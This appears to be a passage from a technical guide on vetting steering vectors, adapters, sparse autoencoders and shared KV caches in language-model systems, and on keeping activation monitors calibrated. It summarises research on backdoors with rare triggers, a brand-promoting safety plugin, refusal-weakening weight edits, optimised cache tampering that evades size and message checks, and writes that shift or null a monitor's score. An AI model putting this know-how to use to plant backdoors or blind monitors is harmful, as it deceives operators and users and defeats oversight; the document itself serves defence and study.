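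The learned repair from Li and Kasneci is more thorough, but it takes about 90 minutes per vector on one data-centre GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reusing earlier results takes less computation but is less effective. They averaged the directions learned from three vectors and removed the average from a fourth vector that steers towards sycophancy. This reduced the fourth vector's harm from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points, whereas removing a direction learned for that vector brought attack success below the level without steering. They tested this only on vectors made without malicious intent, so its value against deliberate poisoning is unknown.

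### Harms that don't involve refusal

The poisoning study tested one harmful goal, weakening refusals, on two models of at most 8 billion parameters. A vector could instead make an assistant favour one company's products or give worse advice to some customers. The model would still refuse harmful requests, and the cosine could be close to zero. Yan and colleagues built a plugin, though not a fixed vector, that made a model promote chosen brands and refuse harmful requests more often than before.

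Finding such effects requires testing the model on the job it does. The insurance company could run several hundred past customer questions with and without the bullet-point vector, then compare the answers on coverage, prices and competitors. This comparison finds only the harms that someone thought to look for. Removing the refusal component does not protect against side effects like these.

For a simple feature like bullet points, the company can avoid most of these problems by making its own vector. It can write 20 prompts, add an instruction to use bullet points to one copy of each, and compute the vector in a few minutes. The vector could still weaken refusals by accident and would need the usual tests, but no outsider would have chosen the prompts. Downloading a vector makes more sense when the feature is hard to describe in a short instruction, because the company then has no easy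 way to build its own.

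## Vetting a learned module whose output depends on the input

A fixed vector adds the same shift to every request, so a few hundred varied tests reveal most of what it does. A controller, an adapter or a feature dictionary computes its change from the activation it receives:

h′ = h + m(h)

Here m is a function, often a small neural network. A reviewer can measure a fixed vector's angle to the refusal direction once, but m can produce a different vector for every activation.

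In the two-number model from earlier, suppose m adds (−3, −4) when the first number exceeds 6 and otherwise adds nothing. The four requests in that example, (5, 2), (3, 4), (0, 0) and (2, −2), pass through unchanged, so the module looks harmless. A request at (7, 1) moves to (4, −3), and its component along the refusal direction drops from 5 to 0. Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor and the input that activates it a trigger.

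### Why random tests miss rare triggers

The arithmetic for refusal tests also applies to backdoor triggers. If 1 input in 10,000 activates the backdoor, 1,000 random tests have only a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including such an input. A 95 percent chance requires about 30,000 tests, and the tester must also notice that the answer is wrong. Yet a service with 100,000 requests a day would activate the backdoor about ten times a day.

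An attacker can make the trigger far rarer by choosing a two-token phrase. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion such phrases, so random testing won't find the trigger, but the attacker can use it at any time.

### The safety plugin that promoted brands

Some hidden behaviour isn't rare at all, but testers miss it because they check only the advertised function. Yan and colleagues built a steering plugin that strengthens refusals as advertised. Its controller reads the activations and chooses between two vectors, one for refusing and one for promoting a brand when the user asks a neutral consumer question. They tested it on five models and six brands. For Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

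| Plugin | Answers that mention Coca-Cola | Safety-related questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84% |
| Refusal vector only | 28.9% | 98% |
| Brand vector only | 100% | 80% |
| Both, with the controller | 97.8% | 98% |

The 97.8 percent attack success rate in the paper's abstract counts every answer that mentions the brand, including those that would have mentioned it without the plugin. The plugin raised the rate by about 71 percentage points. The full plugin reached a higher rate, 100 percent, for Nike on the same model. The lowest rate was 62.2 percent, for Tesla on a smaller Llama model. All the rates are multiples of 1/45, so there were probably 45 questions per brand.

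The plugin raised Mistral 7B's refusal rate on the safety questions from 16 percent to 100 percent. It also raised mentions of Coca-Cola from 12 to 44 across the same 45 shopping questions. A user who tested only refusals would have seen the improvement and missed the promotion. Comparing answers with and without the plugin matters because an assistant that occasionally names Coca-Cola doesn't look suspicious.

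Yan and colleagues also claim that a runtime defence called Scrubbing, which is meant to suppress abnormal changes to the activations and correct their path between layers, reduces attack success by 80 percent. The claim appears in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but the paper gives no algorithm, results table or false-alarm rate, and doesn't state which model or brand the figure refers to. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the Coca-Cola result. Cutting 97.8 percent by 80 percent leaves 19.6 percent, which is below the 26.7 percent that the model reaches with no plugin. The figure could fit a brand that the model rarely mentions by itself, such as Mercedes, but an operator shouldn't rely on Scrubbing until someone documents it.

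### Sparse autoencoders with hidden behaviour

A sparse autoencoder works as a feature dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from the list. An operator can raise or lower any of these values before the decoder runs. The rebuilt activation then replaces the original, so the dictionary changes the host model's computation even when the operator adjusts nothing.

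Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered only the decoder. For any given activation, the list of features stays the same, so someone inspecting it sees nothing unusual. They made three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters insert a harmless "Hello World" statement into programs when nobody had asked for one. They tried each layer separately. The median success rate across layers was between 88 and 92 percent, depending on the model, and the worst layer reached 50 percent.

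A conditional version was supposed to insert the statement when the year in the prompt was 2024 but not when it was 2023. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it behaved as intended in both years on 98.6 percent of tasks. At most layers it worked poorly, with medians of 9 to 14 percent. The poor results at most layers are only mildly reassuring, because an attacker can choose the layer before publishing.

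The usual quality scores were of little use for detecting the problem. One measures how much of the host model's ability to predict text remains after the replacement. For Gemma and Llama it changed by about half a percentage point at most, though at one Qwen layer it fell from 77 to 60 percent. Unaltered autoencoders can also greatly reduce a model's performance, so poor results are easy to excuse. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6 percent of the programming tasks by itself but a median of 20.1 percent with the original autoencoder.

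The original autoencoders never inserted the statement, so comparing outputs with those of a trusted copy would have exposed the unconditional version quickly. The tester would have had to vary the year to find the conditional version. Ahlers and colleagues recommend signing files and varying details that shouldn't matter, such as dates and formatting, but they tested neither measure.

### Backdoors in a model's code and weights

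Models that process images often come with their own program code, which Hugging Face's library runs if the user allows it. Many legitimate models require this permission. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), a small change to that code added a steering vector whenever a trigger appeared in the text. One of the triggers was a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin "o". With a trigger present, two models refused 98.7 to 100 percent of harmless questions about pictures. In another test, they classified every harmful picture as harmless. Accuracy without a trigger didn't change.

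Reading the code was a poor defence. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners reviewed a clean and an altered file for each of two models. Before any warning, none raised a security concern, and most preferred the altered files (8 of 14 for one model and 10 of 14 for the other). After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in one of the two models. The sample was small and the time was short, but the reviewers were given the right files, which a real user wouldn't be. A detector that tracks how activations change from layer to layer did better. It caught 92.4 percent of triggered inputs in one task, with 9.9 percent false alarms, and all of them in another, with 2.6 percent. Briglia and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who spreads the change over several layers.

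An attacker can also build the steering effect into the model's weights. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, edited three chat models so that a trigger makes them less likely to refuse. On one set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 46 to 60 percent of the time with the trigger and 1 to 6 percent without it, which is close to the rate for the unedited models. The edited models kept at least 97 percent of their general ability. Of three defences tested on Llama 3 8B, the best lowered attack success from 53.5 to 10.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for the unedited model. A checksum from the host model's developer would reveal such an edit, unless the developer is the attacker.

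### Finding backdoored adapters from their weights

The hypothetical insurance company received its LoRA adapter as a file of weights. Several detectors examine such files directly, so nobody has to guess the trigger or run the model. These detectors are trained on collections of adapters that researchers made with and without backdoors.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, built a collection of 13,300 adapters. Their detector multiplies out BA for the query and value matrices of every layer and passes the results to a small neural network. For Llama 2 7B that is about a billion numbers per adapter. It classified 98 to 100 percent of adapters correctly when the test adapters were of the same kind as those in training. Its results on other kinds varied widely:

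| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA (variants of LoRA) | 99–100% | 1.00 |
| LoRA | AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts its rank | 50% | 0.00 |
| One type of backdoor | Another type | 50–95% | 0.66–0.99 |
| Three types | A fourth type | 90–95% | 0.92–0.99 |

Guessing would classify half of the test adapters correctly. The AUROC of zero for AdaLoRA is stranger, because it means the detector scored every backdoored adapter lower than every clean one. After training on AdaLoRA, the detector reached 100 percent, so backdoored AdaLoRA adapters do carry a detectable signal, but it differs from the one the detector had learned before. The detector also needs retraining for any host model with different dimensions.

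Detectors were often less accurate on unseen backdoors because the threshold no longer fit. One detector ranked adapters with a new type of backdoor very well, with an AUROC of 0.965, but classified only 64 percent correctly. A company judging a single adapter needs a working threshold, and it can't set one for a type of backdoor it has never seen.

Newer detectors reduce each adapter to a small set of measurements. An adapter's matrix BA is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values give their strengths. If the values are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest pattern makes up 80 percent of the total, compared with 40 percent if they are 4, 3 and 3. Backdoors tend to produce more concentrated updates, closer to the first example. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed 20 such measurements from one layer and classified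 every test adapter correctly for three host models. They tested only 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters per model, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6 percent. The test backdoors used the same two triggers as those in training.

The method did much worse on the PEFTGuard collection. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, compared three detectors on it, including a version of this one with five measurements instead of 20. That version's AUROC was mostly between 0.37 and 0.64, about as good as guessing. Their own detector, which measures every layer and attention head separately, averaged 0.87 on types of backdoor absent from its training, with a low of 0.60. The PEFTGuard detector averaged 0.82. They set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the true number of backdoored adapters, which a real user doesn't know.

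Findings also differ on which features reveal a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of an update's size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for one small Qwen model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size to be among their weakest indicators, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on its own. Perhaps both results partly reflect how each group trained its adapters.

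An attacker can try to evade these detectors too. Sun and colleagues let an attacker train a copy of PEFTGuard and adjust the adapter until it passed. In one setting, every adjusted adapter passed, ordinary accuracy stayed at 96.9 percent, and the backdoor still worked 45.5 percent of the time. These results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that evasion reduces performance too much for the attacker.

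Reviewing a module's weights can also miss a backdoor that comparing outputs would catch. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed a one-page summary of each adapter's weights and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When it reviewed a comparison of outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48, along with 1 of 48 clean ones. The result covers one form of summary and two adapter designs. A clean result from a weight detector is still useful evidence against a crude, familiar backdoor, but it doesn't justify skipping the other checks.

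### What to do when inspection can't settle the matter

The insurance company could train the adapter itself, which takes some staff time and a modest amount of computing because adapters are small. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more work because it requires activations from a very large amount of text. None of these studies measured how much in-house training reduces the risk. Training in-house stops an outsider from choosing the weights, but the training examples can still carry a backdoor. Sun and colleagues planted theirs by altering 5 percent of the examples. If the contractor supplies the examples, the company has to check them too.

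If the module has to come from outside, the host's own code can limit where it writes and how much, since the audited steering libraries don't. A limit on size, as a share c of the activation's length, is

m′ = m · min(1, c‖h‖ / ‖m‖)

For an activation of length 10 and c = 0.05, the longest permitted write is 0.5, so the code would shrink a write of length 2 to a quarter of its length. This takes little compute, but the limit may also weaken the module's intended effect. The limit works on an adapter only if the adapter stays separate from the model's weights, which makes the model slightly slower.

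The evidence that such limits stop backdoors is mixed. The altered autoencoders needed to write to only one layer, so restricting which layers a module can write to isn't enough. Their reconstruction error on ordinary web text was at most about 4 percent higher than the originals', so a size limit loose enough for an unaltered autoencoder would probably let an altered one through. Briglia and colleagues varied the strength of their steering vector, though not to test a defence. For one model, halving the strength lowered the rate of forced refusals from 98.7 to 34.6 percent on one set of questions. The other model refused everything even at the lowest strength they tried. Small writes can also add up, so the operator should limit their total size across all layers as well.

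A stricter option is to confine the module to a known subspace, meaning a short list of permitted directions. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the code replaces m by

m′ = UUᵀm

In the two-number example, suppose the only permitted direction is (1, 0). The harmful write (−3, −4) becomes (−3, 0), and the request at (7, 1) keeps a refusal component of 3.2 instead of dropping to 0. The write still weakens refusal because the permitted direction overlaps with the refusal direction.

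This limit is most useful when one direction is enough. The controller by Hegazy and colleagues, for example, only scales a known vector up or down. If the host's code also caps the scale, a tester can vet the vector at several strengths, as they would a fixed vector, and then check what happens when the strength changes between layers or during an answer. An adapter for insurance terms probably needs many directions, and finding them requires trusted examples and new tests of the adapter's usefulness. None of these studies tested this limit as a defence.

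Attackers can also use subspaces to hide a backdoor, so a module that changes nothing on clean inputs may still be dangerous. Yin and colleagues designed their edit to respond only to parts of the activations that ordinary inputs hardly use. Without this restriction, the attack's success rate when the trigger was absent rose from 2.3 to 63.7 percent. Unlike the defender's limit on the directions a module can write, this restriction controls which inputs the edit responds to.

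The remaining option is to run the same requests with the module on and off and compare the answers. The reviewer caught 41 of 48 backdoored adapters this way, but a simple script caught only 25, so the differences need careful reading. The comparison can expose a backdoor only if some of the inputs activate it, so test sets should vary dates, languages, names and look-alike letters, and cover the company's actual business. The run without the module has to start from an empty KV cache, because the effects of the module's earlier writes stay in the cache.

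Comparing every live request would roughly double the computation, while comparing a random 5 percent would add about 5 percent. If ten requests a day contain the trigger, the sample has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them on a given day and a 97 percent chance within a week. About 70 customers would have received a manipulated answer by the end of that week. Sampling therefore limits how long a backdoor can operate, but it doesn't prevent the first harm or help against an attacker who needs to use the trigger only once.

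## Protecting the internal states that models pass to each other

An operator can vet an adapter once and then check that its file stays the same. A KV cache from another model is new for every request, so the operator has to protect each transfer instead. Someone could alter the cache in transit, the sender could supply a harmful one, or an outsider could use it to recover what the user wrote.

### Merging one model's cache into another's

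Cache-to-Cache, the design by Fu and colleagues, merges a Sharer's KV cache into that of a Receiver, which then writes the answer. Once both models have read the input, the merge takes three steps:

1. The software matches their tokens, since two models may split the same text differently. It turns each of the Receiver's tokens back into text and splits that text the Sharer's way. If this gives several tokens, it keeps the longest.
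2. It pairs the models' layers from the end, last with last, until the shallower model has no layers left.
3. At each pair of layers, the fuser computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the Receiver's cache if the gate for that layer is open.

In one test, the Receiver had 0.6 billion parameters and the Sharer 0.5 billion. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, the Receiver averaged 37 percent alone, 43 percent with a text message from the Sharer and 48 percent with the merged cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced the Receiver's cache with a translation of the Sharer's instead of merging them, the score fell to 21 percent, so the Receiver still needs its own cache.

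Merging outperformed text by 3 to 4 percentage points with two other Sharers. Answers came 1.5 times as fast with one and 14 times as fast with the other, but the second Sharer often failed to follow its instructions and wrote far too much text. The gains were smaller for larger Receivers.

In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) point out two drawbacks of this design: the fuser for that small pair of models takes up 956 MB, and both models have to read the same input. Their fuser takes up only 39 MB and was slightly more accurate. An extended version lets the Sharer read documents that the Receiver hasn't seen and send it a summary of the Sharer's cache. On questions that needed facts from both models' documents, 25.3 percent of the answers matched exactly, compared with 20.5 percent for the best text messages. The first word arrived 8.5 times sooner and the complete answer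 5.3 times sooner.

The extended version is harder to oversee because an answer may depend on documents that the Receiver's operator has never seen. In Cache-to-Cache, the operator has the text that the Sharer read.

### Handing a cache down a chain

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which needs no fuser and no training. LatentMAS runs copies of the same language model as a team of agents, each with different instructions. In the standard chain, a planner passes its work to a critic, the critic to a refiner and the refiner to a solver.

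The planner reads the question and then continues without choosing any words. It takes the vector h from its last layer, converts it into a form that the first layer accepts, and uses the result e as its next input:

e = hW, with W ≈ W(out)⁺W(in)

W(in) is the table of token embeddings, W(out) is the matrix that scores possible output tokens, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that such a matrix has. The planner repeats this for up to 80 steps. The software then copies the planner's KV cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's. The critic and the refiner work the same way, and only the solver writes text. The cache that reaches the solver therefore contains the earlier agents' intermediate results, which no agent wrote out as text.

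Zou and colleagues' headline result is an accuracy gain of up to 14.6 percent over a single model. The average gain they report over a team that exchanges text is 2.8 percent for the chain and 4.6 percent for a design in which several specialists report to a summarizer. These gains seem to be relative. In the 24 comparisons that the main tables list for the chain, the average difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and text did better in four. The speedup is much clearer, at 4 to 4.3 times, so speed is the main reason to accept the risks.

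Whether passing caches is faster than passing text depends on the connection. In a similar system, described below, the caches came to about 279 MB per question and saved an estimated 0.6 seconds compared with text. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second network link would take about 2.2 seconds. Passing caches therefore makes most sense within one machine or over the fast connections inside a data centre.

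### What an altered cache can do

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the internal states in LatentMAS. Their attacker has access to these states while the system runs but can't change visible text. To find a harmful change, they put malicious text into one agent's instructions, kept the questions where this turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and measured how the internal states differed with and without that text. They then added a vector based on these differences to the internal states in runs without malicious text.

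The tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K), science questions (OpenBookQA) and programming (HumanEval+), with a 4-billion-parameter model in every role. The table gives percentage accuracy for two ways of computing the vector. One takes the main pattern in the differences, and the other trains a vector to favour wrong answers. Each range covers three agents or three handoffs.

| Task | No attack | Main pattern, inside one agent | Main pattern, at a handoff | Trained vector, inside one agent | Trained vector, at a handoff |
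|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87 | 69–87 | 43–50 | 20–29 | 3–20 |
| OpenBookQA | 91 | 87–88 | 72–75 | 40–56 | 0–7 |
| HumanEval+ | 60 | 43–64 | 40–43 | 3–43 | 0–46 |

Changing a handoff usually did more damage than changing the states inside one agent. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the receiving agent uses the cache directly in its computation, without a step for reinterpreting or correcting a message. In one exception, on the programming task, the trained vector left accuracy at 3 percent when applied inside the refiner but at 46 percent when applied to the refiner's handoff.

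Accuracy also depended on which part of the cache was changed. On GSM8K, with the main-pattern vector, it averaged 47 percent when both keys and values were altered, 66 percent for keys alone and 88 percent for values alone. Altered keys can direct the model's attention to the wrong tokens.

The researchers selected these results by searching the layers, trying eight strengths at the best layer, and reporting the most damaging setting that still produced well-formed answers. Across all valid GSM8K settings that changed both keys and values, median accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 43 percent for the most damaging setting. An attacker who can test many settings could run the same search, so the most damaging result is the better guide to the worst case. The changes to handoffs also kept 92 percent of their effect on new questions.

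Wang and colleagues used two kinds of control to check whether the damage depended on the vector's direction. Random vectors applied at the same place and strength did less harm in all 12 comparisons, by 19 points on average. One still cut accuracy to 72 percent, so random changes can also do harm. Vectors computed from ordinary variation between unattacked runs also did much less damage. In one example, the altered system treated a problem about calories as if it allowed only whole servings and answered 0 grams instead of 48, the same mistake the malicious text had caused.

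The study measured only whether answers became wrong, not whether an altered cache can weaken refusals, leak private data or make an agent misuse its tools. Steering vectors can weaken refusals, so altered caches probably can too.

### Checking the message and the size of the cache

One possible defence is to require a readable message with every cache and check the message. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tests this on a team of specialist agents that each hold part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short message and a full KV cache. A verifier reads the messages and can exclude a specialist, but it can't read the caches.

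The main tests used 65 questions and a 4-billion-parameter model. Without an attack, the team of specialists gave the exact answer to 33.8 percent of the questions with caches and 23.1 percent with text alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then compromised one specialist per question by altering the part of its cache that holds its unspoken reasoning, leaving the visible message unchanged. A second defence measured the size of each specialist's keys and excluded any specialist whose keys were more than 1.25 times the typical size. The table shows the percentage of exact answers, which was 32.3 without an attack in these runs.

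| Change to the cache | No defence | Message check | Size check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0 | 15.4 | 33.8 |
| Values multiplied by eight | 0 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Optimized values of normal size | 7.7 | Not tested | 7.7 |

The message check failed because the messages still looked plausible. It did little better when a specialist openly argued for a wrong answer. In that test, the verifier excluded 33 of 65 dishonest specialists and 89 of 188 honest ones, which is close to chance.

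The size check worked perfectly on the two crude attacks but missed all 65 caches from an attacker who kept the keys at a normal size and used the coordinator's weights to find the most damaging values. On 100 questions from another dataset, the same attack cut exact answers from 47 to 16 percent, and the check again missed every case. A trained detector also excluded none of the 65 compromised specialists once the attacker optimized against it.

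For the optimized attack, the attacker needs the model's weights and a separate calculation for each question. Reusing the changes from one question on another did much less damage. But anyone can download the weights of an open model, so an operator who uses one shouldn't rely on these requirements to prevent the attack.

### Authenticating each cache

Brito and Baquero's remedy is to check where a cache came from and whether anyone changed it, without judging its contents. It uses an HMAC, a standard method that combines a hash with a secret key. Anyone can compute the ordinary hash of an altered file, but only someone with the key can compute a matching HMAC. The sender lists what belongs together in a short record, the manifest, and computes

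tag = HMAC(key; sender, session, model, hash of the message, shape of the cache, hash of the cache)

The insurance company from the earlier examples could use this for the cache that it receives from its supplier. An exchange about a burst pipe would go like this:

1. Before the service starts, the company and the supplier agree on a secret key.
2. The supplier's model processes the conversation and produces a cache of, say, 262 MB, along with the message "Check the exclusion for frozen pipes."
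3. The supplier's server hashes the cache and the message, fills in the manifest and computes the tag. The tag is only 32 bytes long, however large the cache is.
4. The company's server receives everything and hashes the cache and the message again. It checks that the manifest names the right supplier, the right model and the current session, and then computes the tag with its own copy of the key.
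5. If everything matches, the fuser merges the cache into the host model's. If anything differs, the server discards the cache before the host model can use it.

Changing even one number in the cache changes its hash, and an attacker without the key can't compute a valid tag for the new hash. A cache resent from an earlier session still has a valid tag but fails the session check. In a long conversation, the manifest should also number each transfer, because otherwise an older cache from the same session would pass.

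The tag covers exact bytes, so the supplier has to compute it after any compression. The company also has to use the same copy of the cache that it checked. If the cache goes back into shared storage after the check, someone could change it there.

In the study, the check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. This replay used only the recorded identity and metadata of each cache, because the earlier attack experiments had not saved the full caches. Separate tests on real arrays covered the contents, and the check rejected a change to a single value, a change of sign, a wrong session and a wrong key. A correctly built HMAC normally gets a perfect score, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. It isn't comparable to the detection rate of a monitor, which has to estimate whether something looks suspicious.

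The system also needs a rule for what to do when a check fails. On the 65 questions, leaving out the affected specialist gave 33.8 percent exact answers, about as many as without an attack, while using only the specialist's visible message gave 18.5 percent. On the other dataset, the two rules did about equally well, at 45 and 46 percent. The insurance company's choice is simpler because its host model can answer from its own cache.

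### A dishonest sender with a valid key

The tag proves only that someone with the key signed these bytes. A harmful cache can still carry a valid tag if an attacker controls the supplier's server, the supplier is dishonest, or its model has a backdoor that nobody there knows about. Brito and Baquero state this limit. Their most damaging attacks came from compromised specialists, and the HMAC would have accepted those caches if the specialists had signed them.

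In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) try to narrow this gap by placing a watermark inside the cache. The sender uses a secret key and the input to generate a faint pattern of positive and negative changes, then adds it to the cache's keys and values. A verifier with the secret key checks whether the pattern is intact. It recognized the watermark in all 1,500 transfers tested, with no false positives. In separate tests, it rejected 99.8 percent of caches that an attacker had copied from an earlier question. It also identified all 17 layers that an attacker had altered, whereas an HMAC over the whole cache can't show which layers changed. The watermark had no significant effect on accuracy.

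In Beheshti and Xu's design, each agent has its own secret key for watermarking the cache it passes on. They write that a compromised sender can't produce a valid watermark without the key, but acknowledge elsewhere that a compromised agent could use its own key to mark a corrupted cache. Their partial defense relies on each agent in a chain adding to the cache it received. The earlier agents' watermarks should still be there, so a later check can find an agent that damaged them. The check worked in all 500 tests over three handoffs, but it doesn't help if the compromised agent leaves the earlier part alone and puts the harmful content in its own addition.

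A watermark can therefore supplement an HMAC but can't replace it. The company can't use either to check whether the supplier computed the cache honestly, so it still has to treat the cache as the output of an untrusted module. It can compare answers with and without the cache, limit how much the fuser may change, and let the host model answer alone when the stakes are high.

### Reading the user's words from a cache

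Someone who obtains a cache can also often recover the user input it was computed from. There are three known ways to do this: calculating backwards from the stored keys and values, guessing the text and comparing the cache each guess produces with the original, and getting a model to repeat what the cache contains. An attacker can find caches in logs, in shared storage or on a compromised machine. An HMAC doesn't prevent this recovery, because it leaves the cache readable.

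A defence called KV-Cloak reversibly scrambles the cache with secret matrices. Against all three attacks, it reduced the reconstructed text to random noise, with almost no loss of accuracy and little extra computation. It protects the cache only from people who lack the secret, because a recipient who can reverse the scrambling can recover the original cache and reconstruct the same information from it.

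Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, try to limit what even the recipient can learn. They pass each cache through a small trained network before sending it. During training, a second network tries to reconstruct the private input from the result, and the first learns to prevent this while keeping the cache useful. It minimizes

L(task) − β · L(reconstruction)

Each L is an error. A low first term means the agents still perform their task, and a high reconstruction error means the private input is hard to recover. The constant β sets the weight given to privacy.

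They compared this with two other defences on a chain of four agents, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a test set about handling private information. A language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original.

| Protection | Private inputs recovered | Tasks correct | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72% | 0.78 |
| Agents trained not to reveal private data | 84.5% | 70% | 0.61 |
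| Random noise added to the caches | 33.2% | 42% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 71% | 0.71 |

Training the agents to be discreet hardly reduced the leak, because the private data stayed in the cache even when the agents didn't mention it. Checking only the text would miss the leak. Adding noise hid the data but ruined much of the agents' work. LCGuard did best on both counts, though an attacker could still recover about one private input in five.

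LCGuard's drawbacks are moderate. Passing caches was 4.1 times as fast as exchanging text, and adding LCGuard reduced this to 3.6 times. Training took 3 to 8 hours on data-centre GPUs for each combination of model and team. Stronger privacy also makes the agents less useful. In a separate test, raising β from 0.25 to 2 lowered the recovery rate from 32 to 19.5 percent but also lowered helpfulness from 0.73 to 0.54.

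Some of the evidence for LCGuard is weaker than the table suggests. When Asif and colleagues varied the size of the attacker's network, the recovery rate rose from 28.5 percent for the smallest to 36.5 percent for the largest, and a real attacker could train an even larger one. For two of the models, their tables also list the same recovery rates and helpfulness scores for every method on two different test sets, to three decimal places. This is probably a mistake in the tables, so the results for those models deserve less trust.

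It is also unclear how much of the cache LCGuard protects. Asif and colleagues write that they apply it to the keys and values of the last layer, but LatentMAS passes on the caches of all layers. Any layer passed on unprotected could reveal the input, so an operator should check which layers are protected before relying on the method.

LCGuard would do little for the insurance company, because the supplier's model has to read the customer's conversation to produce its cache, so the supplier sees the text anyway. Cache-to-Cache requires both models to read the same input, so if the company removed names and policy numbers from the supplier's copy, it would have to remove them from the host model's copy too. Asif and colleagues tested only agents built on the same model and leave teams of different models to future work.

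The company can still keep outsiders from reading the caches. It should encrypt the connection, keep caches out of its logs and delete them when the conversation ends. If it also scrambles the caches, the sender has to do that before computing the HMAC, so that the tag covers the bytes it sends.

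## Checking that activation monitors still work

Suppose the insurance company trained its fraud monitor on the host model alone and chose a threshold that flags 1 percent of honest conversations. It then added the bullet-point vector at layer 12, the adapter and the supplier's cache. The monitor reads layer 20, so it now scores activations that all three modules have changed, but its weights and threshold were fitted to the unchanged activations. It keeps producing scores without an error message, even though the scores now have a different meaning.

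### What a write does to a linear monitor

A linear monitor computes s = w·h + b and raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold T. If a module adds αv at the layer the monitor reads, the score becomes

s′ = w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

The added term, w·v, doesn't depend on h, so every score moves by the same amount. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. The share of requests that score above T does change, unless w·v is zero.

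In the two-number model, with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and T = 2.3, the harmful requests score 4.6 and 5.0 and the harmless ones 0 and −0.4. Adding half of v = (3, 4) raises every score by 2.5. The harmless requests then score 2.5 and 2.1, so one triggers a false alarm. Subtracting half of v instead lowers the harmful requests' scores to 2.1 and 2.5, so the monitor misses one. The AUROC is 1 with no change, with the addition and with the subtraction.

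Shifts this large are realistic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scales its vectors so that a strength of 1 equals the difference between the average activation with a behaviour and the average without it. At that strength, a vector along the direction the monitor reads would give the average harmless request the same score as the average harmful one.

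Removing a direction v̂ has a different effect:

s′ = w·h − (w·v̂)(h·v̂) + b

If v̂ points the same way as w, the first two terms cancel and every request scores b. The AUROC then falls to 0.5, and changing the threshold doesn't help. If v̂ only partly overlaps with w, the monitor keeps the signal along the component of w orthogonal to v̂.

A controller or an adapter writes a vector m(h) that depends on the input, so the monitor's score changes by w·m(h), which differs between requests. This can change the ranking of requests as well as the false-alarm rate.

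The monitor's layer also matters. A write at layer 12 can't affect a monitor at layer 10 in the same forward pass, because computation runs only from lower layers to higher ones. The monitor's scores for the prompt are therefore exactly what they would be without the module. This makes an early layer a good place to check what users are asking for, but useless for detecting the write itself. During the answer, the write can still affect layer 10 indirectly, because it may change which token the model picks, and that token is an input to the next pass. Moving the fraud monitor to layer 10 would prevent the bullet-point vector from directly affecting it, but not the adapter or the received cache, which change all 32 layers.

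### When the monitor reads a later layer

The formula for an added vector is exact only if the monitor reads the layer where the module writes. The residual stream carries αv on to later layers, but those layers also compute their own additions from the changed activation. With r(h) for everything they add before the monitor reads the result,

s′ = s + α(w·v) + w·[r(h + αv) − r(h)]

The last term depends on the request. Attention passes its scores through a softmax, the MLP is non-linear, and normalisation rescales each activation according to its size, so the same write has a different effect on different inputs.

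The effect of a small write is nearly linear. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the write's size, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that normalisation keeps the later layers' additions within a fixed bound, however large α becomes. The effect can still vary a lot within that bound. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a change that rotated the activation grew 24.8-fold by the final layer, while one of equal size that only changed its length grew 7.8-fold. An operator has to measure the shift at layer 20, because w and v alone aren't enough to calculate it.

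### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If a module raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the monitor will flag every harmless request that would previously have scored above 1.03, which is 15 percent of them. A company that receives 10,000 harmless requests a day would then get about 1,500 false alarms a day instead of 100.

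Suppose also that harmful requests average 3, with the same spread:

| Shift in all scores | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 27% | 0.98 |
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
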